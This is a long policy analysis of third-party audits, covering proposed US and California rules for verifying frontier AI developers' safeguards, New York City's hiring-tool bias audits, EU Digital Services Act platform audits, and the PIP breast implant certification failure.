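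The bill's coverage has a more serious flaw. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers need either kind of check only if they pass thresholds for both revenue and spending. A company that spent $12 billion before it sold much would therefore escape the adequacy assessment. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. As more efficient algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the Under Secretary could not lower the computing threshold in response.

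An adverse assessment would not by itself stop a release either. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is adequate. The developer would then report to the Under Secretary. The bill does not directly require the developer to adopt the recommendations, though later regulations might.

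The bill provides much stronger powers for an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring ten years in prison. Most bad assessments would probably warrant more than an exchange of letters but fall short of the imminent catastrophic risk needed to use these powers.

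### Who hires the auditor and what the auditor sees

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire and pay both kinds of checker. The bill forbids developers to make a compliance auditor's payment depend on the result, and SB 813 has a similar rule for California's IVOs. The federal bill contains no such ban for its own IVOs, though later regulations could add one. A ban prevents the crudest kind of bribe. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a friendlier one when the contract ends, and neither text limits how often a developer may switch. (Financial auditing has decades of experience with this problem.)

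The federal bill also requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, which is strange because AI developers would pay their fees once they are licensed. Much depends on the detailed rules on funding and conflicts of interest, which the Under Secretary would write. It is unclear, for example, whether METR's free use of companies' models would count against it.

The federal bill would give auditors much better access than they have in current practice. An IVO could demand unredacted documents, systems and interviews with staff, and would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report. A developer could impose confidentiality rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. Compliance auditors would get a similar right, but the developer could restrict their note-taking and copying, and an auditor without notes would find it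 hard to defend a disputed finding six months later.

The IVO would report at least once every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could not veto a report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's second review. The IVO's duties would cover internal use of models as well as public release, which partly addresses the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues describe. Their plan for a lead auditor with specialist subcontractors is also compatible with the bill, which lets an IVO subcontract parts of the work while remaining responsible for all of it.

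The public would see only a summary and a redacted report, which the developer must publish within 30 days. The developer may redact trade secrets, matters of national security and its "risk-prevention mechanisms". An adequacy assessment is largely about those mechanisms, so a broad reading of that term could let the developer remove most of what an outside expert would want to check. The Under Secretary can review an IVO report's redactions at the request of federal or participating state law officers. Journalists and researchers cannot request a review, and the bill exempts IVO reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests.

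The bill seems to contradict itself on compliance audits. One clause gives federal officials only the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. This looks like a drafting error, but how it is resolved would determine whether the government can read in full the audits it has ordered.

California's law gives IVOs no right of access, so they would have to negotiate it with each developer. Each IVO must report its methods and relevant changes in its funding to the state every year. The statute does not require anyone to publish what an IVO finds at a particular company.

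### Losing a licence

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence. Some are conventional, such as a misleading plan or a loss of independence, but two are much more unusual.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate protection, even if the IVO was not careless. The IVO can keep its licence only if it shows that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to apply the remedy was to blame. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if changes in technology make the IVO's methods obsolete.

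Both rules are based on the assumption that verifiers will fail, and they remove those that do. Other parts of the bill help to find the failures. An IVO that determines that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the original findings are reproducible. But California's grounds for ending a designation concern the IVO's conduct, such as conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, and do not directly include the safety of the systems it assessed.

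An IVO that could lose its licence over an unreported fault has a reason to report every fault it can imagine. If every assessment lists 80 deficiencies, officials will have trouble finding the two that matter, and developers will learn to ignore the list. The wording partly guards against this, because a vague warning would hardly count as identifying the relevant failure and recommending an adequate remedy. But an IVO could still attach a specific and expensive remedy to every remote risk, since the developer would pay for it.

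However, the IVO also has to keep its customers, and this may well matter more. Suppose an IVO has two clients that pay the same fee. If it is strict, there is a 20% chance each year that one of them leaves, an average loss of 0.2 contracts a year. If it is lenient, there is a 2% chance each year that it loses its licence and both clients, an average loss of 0.04 contracts a year. The figures are invented, but they show why a severe penalty can be a weak deterrent. Losing its licence does the most damage to an IVO with many clients, but few developers are large enough to need an IVO.

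The chance of revocation may be low because inadequate protection is hard to prove. A disaster does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate, since a one in 10,000 event will sometimes happen, and the absence of a disaster proves even less. The Under Secretary would have to reassess the developer's safeguards, and would have a stake in the result because granting the licence requires a finding that every element of the IVO's plan is adequate.

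The worst problem is probably how the rules treat an IVO that discovers its own mistake. If an IVO approves a developer's safeguards in January and realises in March that it missed a flaw, it must report the flaw within seven days. Reporting it does not protect the IVO's licence, because the exemption protects IVOs that report developers' faults but does not cover failures that come from a deficiency in the IVO's own assessment. An IVO that admits its methods are out of date also gives the Under Secretary a ground for revoking its licence. Congress could fix this fairly easily, for instance by sparing an IVO that promptly reports an honest error, or by suspending its licence while it repairs its methods.

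The rule on obsolete methods also falls short of planned adaptation as McCray and colleagues define it. The bill lets expert panels advise on revoking licences, but it gives licences no expiry date and sets no schedule for re-examining an IVO's methods, so somebody has to notice that the methods are out of date.

### Lawsuits as a check on the checker

The licence matters so much partly because the FRONTIER Act would remove most other consequences of a bad assessment. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. The bill sets no fine for IVOs that lie in their reports,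 although lying to federal officials is already a crime.

There is a decent case for this immunity. A catastrophe could cost billions, and a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not survive a single lawsuit over one. Without protection, perhaps no sensible organisation would apply for a licence. But the immunity also removes most of the scrutiny that lawsuits provide, because victims' lawyers have a strong motive to find a verifier's errors and courts can force it to hand over documents.

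The federal bill does not extend the immunity to developers. As introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 did offer developers protection from lawsuits if their AI had passed certification. The argument for such protection is that developers otherwise have little reason to volunteer for an audit, since they must pay for it, expose their secrets and create a written record of their weaknesses that a plaintiff can use later.

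A legal shield has the most effect when the certificate is wrong, because someone hurt by a badly certified model would bear the loss and no court would fully examine what the certifier had missed. The developer would also choose the certifier, so it could look for the cheapest and most lenient one.

The law the governor signed drops the shield. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the statute's text as reproduced by GovBuddy. A developer can offer its audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can answer that the auditor saw an older version of the system or never looked at the part that failed. This seems clearly better, because it lets a court find that the auditor was wrong.

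It also means that SB 813 neither requires audits nor does much to reward them, so demand will have to come from customers, insurers, other laws or the fear of being sued. Developers have reason to fear lawsuits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its public share offering. A developer facing this risk might well pay for evidence that it had been careful, but California's criteria for IVOs are not due until 2028.

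### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose that a government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed to achieve the outcomes.

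The usual objection is that private regulators would compete on leniency, because their customers are the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark respond that government oversight would prevent this. If a private regulator must meet the public target to stay in business, it can compete on cost and ingenuity but not by lowering its standards.

How well this answer works depends on whether officials can measure the outcome. They can count how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, so a lax verifier's record would look bad within months. But catastrophes are rare enough that even a lax verifier would probably have a clean record for years. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year is 2% under lax verification and 0.2% under strict verification. Over five years, the lax verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record and the strict one 99%, so officials could learn almost nothing from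 five clean years about which kind they had, even though the lax one allows ten times the risk. For catastrophic risks, the government would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' work directly, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a regulatory market. It compels the largest developers to buy a licensed service and lets IVOs propose their own methods. It orders the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which would at least show Congress whether a real market had formed. The two state laws each provide only one side of such a market, with Illinois creating demand for audits and California recognizing suppliers.

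OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework also calls for third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations that must be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. An audit requirement, for example, does little until there are standards to audit against and qualified auditors.

Obernolte's bill deals with this partly by delaying the adequacy requirement, so that developers aren't ordered to hire verifiers that don't exist. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules, and the requirement starts to apply up to a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence. But the requirement never begins if no applicant qualifies, and it is delayed if the Under Secretary is slow to approve one. The bill has no fallback, such as assessment by government staff.

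### The White House accord

Donald Trump signed the accord of 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting without signing (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord has no licences, thresholds or penalties, but the companies promised "robust internal controls", an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The text adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

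Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. The Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the accord, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

In early December the companies agreed on dates for their commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

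The order of these dates is a problem because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards have to exist. Each company will then write its own standards, so six auditors could each report full compliance with a different set. There is also no deadline for finishing the audits, and on New Year's Day all six companies could have signed contracts with no audit under way.

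The dated commitments leave each company to negotiate Bogen's questions about scope, access and publication with the auditor it pays. They also do not mention anyone who would audit the auditors.

The accord could still do some good. It covers companies that have shown outsiders less than Anthropic has, and it will force them to find an auditor and agree on terms. It will be easy to spot a company that hasn't hired one, at least if the companies name their auditors. A company that advertised an audit it never had might also face claims that it deceived its customers or investors.

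Clayton could go further and let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, but it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has legal power over it. A task force without statutory authority could not supervise an AI equivalent in the same way.

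### If Congress overrides the states

The accord fills a gap left by Congress. Duball reports that at the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI and Congress was at an impasse. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, the act would block states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits for catastrophic risk. It would probably preempt the Illinois audit requirement but not California's SB 813, which requires nothing of developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

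One national standard would spare developers from overlapping audits, and the federal adequacy assessment goes further than either state law. But the bill would override state requirements as soon as it became law, before its own requirements took effect. If it became law in December 2027, Illinois would lose its audits just before the first ones were due. Developers would then have until December 2028 to arrange a federal compliance audit, and longer for an adequacy assessment if the first IVO took time to get its licence.

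## Audits of algorithms already required in New York City and the European Union

Two laws already require companies to pay outsiders to audit their algorithms, while Illinois's audits of frontier developers don't begin until 2028. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a requirement for yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The European Union's largest online platforms published their first independent audits in late 2024.

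### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions, such as a program that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

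The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the percentage of that group the tool selects divided by the percentage it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of the group with the highest rate, the first group's ratio is 30/50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle a court case.

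Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Under the official guidance in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers don't have to take any specific action after a bad result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 and keeps using the tool has complied with the law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men.

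The ratio also swings widely when groups are small. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and three of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.33. A fourth high score would have raised it to 0.44. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This reduces some of the noise, but the applicants left out are mostly Native American and Pacific Islander.

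The employer or the tool's vendor hires the auditor. New York City bars auditors who helped to build or use the tool, or who have a financial stake in either company, but it does not license or approve auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

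### Employers decide whether the law covers them

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The results were hardly better for the 267 employers that had New York jobs open at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

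The numbers aren't enough to conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 30% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 35% each, doesn't need an audit. Another employer that gives the same tool's score 40%, and the interview and work sample 30% each, does. People outside the two companies can't see these weights, so they can't tell which employer needs an audit.

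Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law, has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or has posted the audit where nobody can find it. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law may therefore have changed some employers' behaviour in ways that a count of audits does not show.

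The 5% figure is not a good estimate for New York employers in general. The sample came largely from companies that recruit Cornell graduates, and the researchers added employers whose audits they already knew about, which probably raised the rate.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for using an unaudited tool is $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 would give the plaintiff's lawyers evidence. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the Cornell team found were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that. This is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results,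 but it doesn't prove that they were.

### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year gathering every public audit they could find. In this larger collection of 116 audits, the results were less favorable, with 53% containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between the two studies is smaller than it seems because one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%, and the city's worked example of a single audit has 23 ratios.

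Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Hispanic applicants and 50% of the most successful group, so the ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants do not give their race. If all 50 were Hispanic and the tool rejected them all, the Hispanic selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

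Gerchick and colleagues repeated this exercise for the published ratios and found that 70% of them could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The city sensibly bars auditors from filling in the missing data by guessing people's race, for instance with software, but this means the data stay incomplete.

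Auditors may use invented "test data" when too little real data exists, and 16% of the reports did. In some cases the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to look fair however biased the real tool is, so they are almost useless for judging it. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which helps with small samples, but readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were on.

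### State auditors check the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the Comptroller's December 2025 report.

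The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. Nobody has established that all 17 were real violations, and the department declined to investigate them fully.

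The 32 companies were also the easy cases, because academics and civil-liberties campaigners had already found their published audits. The sample could not have included a company that used a tool but published nothing.

The department relied mostly on complaints to find companies like that, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even with a working hotline, applicants seldom know that an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

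The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which isn't very reassuring because it had hardly looked for them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It rejected recommendations to study why so few people complain and to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, citing a lack of resources.

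That excuse may be weaker now. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes a department with more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who is generally taking a more aggressive approach to enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Audits of the largest platforms

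The EU's Digital Services Act, which is separate from its AI Act, places its strictest rules on very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission publishes a list of them. Articles 34 and 35 require each service to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on online advertising, explains that if the result is not positive, the company must take measures to implement the auditor's recommendations.

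The company picks its own auditor. The Commission's detailed rules also require the company to verify that the auditor is competent and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. Three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

An auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion, or decline to give one. Every report in 2024 except the one on Wikipedia contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). By the end of the 2025 round, companies had published reports on 21 of the 23 services covered, and 19 of those 21 received negative opinions. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully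 positive one.

A service counted as negative if it failed even one of the Digital Services Act's many duties. In 2025, the rules on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. The 2024 results were much better on systemic risk, the core of the act. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found negative opinions on systemic risk for only one company, X. Most of the others were positive, some with comments.

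Auditors reached these favourable opinions mainly by checking paperwork. They asked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to some countermeasure. In effect, they judged compliance with the platform's own procedures rather than adequacy. For example, a platform must reassess its risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none of the three said that a particular launch should have triggered an assessment. Saying so would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

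The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) makes a similar criticism. It describes auditors as reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in any depth, especially those from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Albert is somewhat more forgiving, because auditors had no settled benchmarks and most chose caution over personal judgement.

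### When the Commission is investigating

In 2024, auditors declined to give an opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised its members that they should often withhold judgement in such cases, because the Commission might have evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

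The argument about evidence is not very convincing, because an auditor never sees everything and can state what an opinion rests on. The policy also rules out an outside opinion when there is most reason to want one. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave its opinions even though the Commission was investigating X too, contrary to the industry's advice. Several of the opinions were negative. X had told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it. FTI also objected that X had treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach purely as a safeguard, without considering that leaving the posts up might create risk.

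X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly, it said, because the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it periodically to protect independence. But X chose the timing and the replacement, and the only negative opinions it had received on systemic risk were absent from the next report. A frontier developer could do much the same under the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

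The Commission could have objected to auditors withholding opinions in this way, but as of December 2025 it had not said publicly whether they may. It is also unclear whether FTI's findings played any part in its investigation. When the Commission fined X €120 million that month, it relied on its own legal findings, and the fine concerned transparency duties, not systemic risk. The act does not oblige the Commission to wait for an auditor or to agree with one. This helps protect against bad audits, but it also means that a good audit may have no effect.

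### The 2026 reports

Companies had not published all of their 2026 reports by 1 December, so a full count of this year's opinions is not yet possible. Most companies now compare their measures for protecting minors with the guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

Pornhub again refused to verify the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

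This might suggest that auditors become bolder once a regulator tells them what to look for, but the choice of auditor may matter as much as the criteria. Pornhub's auditor, FTI, was willing to criticise X before any such guidelines existed. Pornhub has not changed its policy despite two negative ratings.

AI is taking up more of the reports. Scott and Jahangir write that X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere. Regulators, however, are investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. If X's auditor follows the industry's advice again, it will give no opinion on the matters under investigation.

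In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will therefore have to pay for yearly audits of how ChatGPT handles systemic risks in Europe. These audits will not cover models OpenAI uses only internally, so they are vulnerable to the portfolio blindness Brundage and colleagues describe.

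### Scope, criteria and someone to read the reports

The two laws have nearly opposite weaknesses. New York City's law gave auditors a formula but let employers decide whether they needed an audit. In the European Union, anyone can look up which services need an audit, but auditors have no agreed way to judge whether a platform has reduced its risks enough.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a law with simple thresholds should leave little doubt about which ones it covers. But audits of frontier AI will probably have the same problem as Europe's, because nobody has a formula for catastrophic risk. Without one, an auditor can always fall back on checking whether the developer has filled in its own forms. New York's experience suggests that even a formula would not be enough, since an auditor can apply it correctly to made-up data.

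Some of the remedies would take little effort. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place, and that old audits stay online when new ones appear. A city could also require employers that use hiring software without an audit to file a short statement of why they are exempt. Inspectors would then have a claim to check in many cases of "null compliance."

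None of this would help much unless officials read the audits and acted on them. The state's auditors found their 17 potential violations in documents that the city had already reviewed. The European Commission could tell auditors that an open investigation does not excuse them from commenting on a matter, and ask any platform that replaces a critical auditor to explain why.

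## Product certification in Europe, from breast implants to the AI Act

European product law is stricter, at least on paper, than the Digital Services Act, under which a platform can fail its audit and stay online. The makers of many risky products cannot sell them until a private certifier approves. The maker of a breast implant, for example, hires a *notified body*, a testing or certification firm that a national government has designated for this work. If the firm approves the implant, the maker can put a CE mark on it and sell it throughout the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, relies on the same kind of firm for some AI systems.

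### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial-grade silicone gel, which was cheaper and more dangerous than medical-grade gel (Hielard and Taix, 2018). More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. For years PIP held valid certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company.

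The certificates could be right about PIP's documents and wrong about its implants because of how the checking worked:

1. PIP submitted a design for an implant filled with medical-grade gel from Nusil, an American supplier. The design met the legal requirements.
2. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality management system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making and testing implants, and keeping records.
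3. Auditors returned periodically to see whether PIP followed these procedures. They made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance.
4. PIP hid the industrial gel and the related paperwork before the auditors arrived, so they saw Nusil gel and records of Nusil gel.
5. After the auditors left, PIP went back to using the industrial gel.

TÜV Rheinland had approved a sound implant, but PIP mostly made a different one. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland says that PIP systematically concealed the evidence and that the certifier's role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. That description is fair, but the lack of product testing was a flaw in the role. Cutting open a few implants from a hospital's stock and analysing the gel would have revealed more than another visit to the factory.

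Surgeons eventually noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. France's medical device regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland suspended the certificates only after that. People outside the certification system caught the fraud, and only after implants had begun to fail in patients.

### What the certifier owed the patients

PIP went out of business, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008, and her case reached the EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records (European Court of Justice, 2017). But once it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps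 necessary to do its job.

The court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients. It left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim money from one (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*).

If a certifier's duty begins only when evidence appears, the certifier has little reason to look for evidence. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, partly addressed this problem in October 2018. TÜV Rheinland had said that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *French Supreme Court* (2019), the judges concluded that TÜV Rheinland should therefore have investigated further, which might have revealed that PIP's purchases of Nusil gel bore no relation to the number of implants it sold.

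In an invented example, a company sells 100,000 implants that each take 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices covered only ten tonnes, two thirds of the gel would have come from somewhere else. PIP could hide drums of silicone for a day, but faking years of matching purchase and sales records would have been much harder. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to make a similar comparison between the computing power a developer uses and the training runs it reports.

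The lawsuits produced contradictory rulings. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about $3,300 to each of 1,700 women. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, the order applied whether or not PIP had deceived the company. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018.

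A Paris appeal court then held TÜV Rheinland liable for part of the period. It dismissed many other claims, including those over implants from before September 2006, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) explains. Schmitt lost her case in Germany. A certifier deciding how thoroughly to inspect could not have learned much from these rulings about what a mistake would cost it.

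### Surprise visits and a shortage of certifiers

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the PIP scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device rules. The regulation that followed in 2017 requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years, in addition to their regular audits. During these visits, they must test a sample of devices, or of the production process, against the approved design, which directly addresses the PIP problem.

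Under the regulation, experts from the European Commission and other countries now help assess a certification firm before its national government designates it as a notified body. It also limits how long the same lead auditor can work with one manufacturer and requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for potential claims.

If a certifier made a surprise visit exactly every five years, the minimum required, a fraud that began at a random moment would run for two and a half years on average before the next visit. This binding rule is weaker than the Commission's 2013 recommendation of one visit every three years.

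The reform also created a bottleneck in certification. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again under stricter rules, and manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's proposal to extend the deadlines. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and to the end of 2028 for most others.

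Some of this delay was probably justified, since hospitals could have run out of useful devices if the EU had enforced the original dates. But it lets devices certified under the old rules stay on sale for about a decade after the EU decided those rules were inadequate.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act places its main product requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are high-risk because of their use. Others are products that the EU already regulates, such as software that diagnoses disease, or safety components of such products. The maker must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Before selling the system, the maker must also show that it meets these requirements, through a process called conformity assessment.

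The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the amendments of July 2026 give the following division of labour:

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, border control or courts | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities | 2 December 2027 |
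| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements added to the assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires, under AI rules that the Commission has yet to write | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists need no outside assessor. For hiring software, the EU sets requirements but lets the maker decide whether its tool meets them, though authorities can still investigate after the tool goes on sale. New York City's law is almost the reverse, since it requires an outside auditor but has no pass mark.

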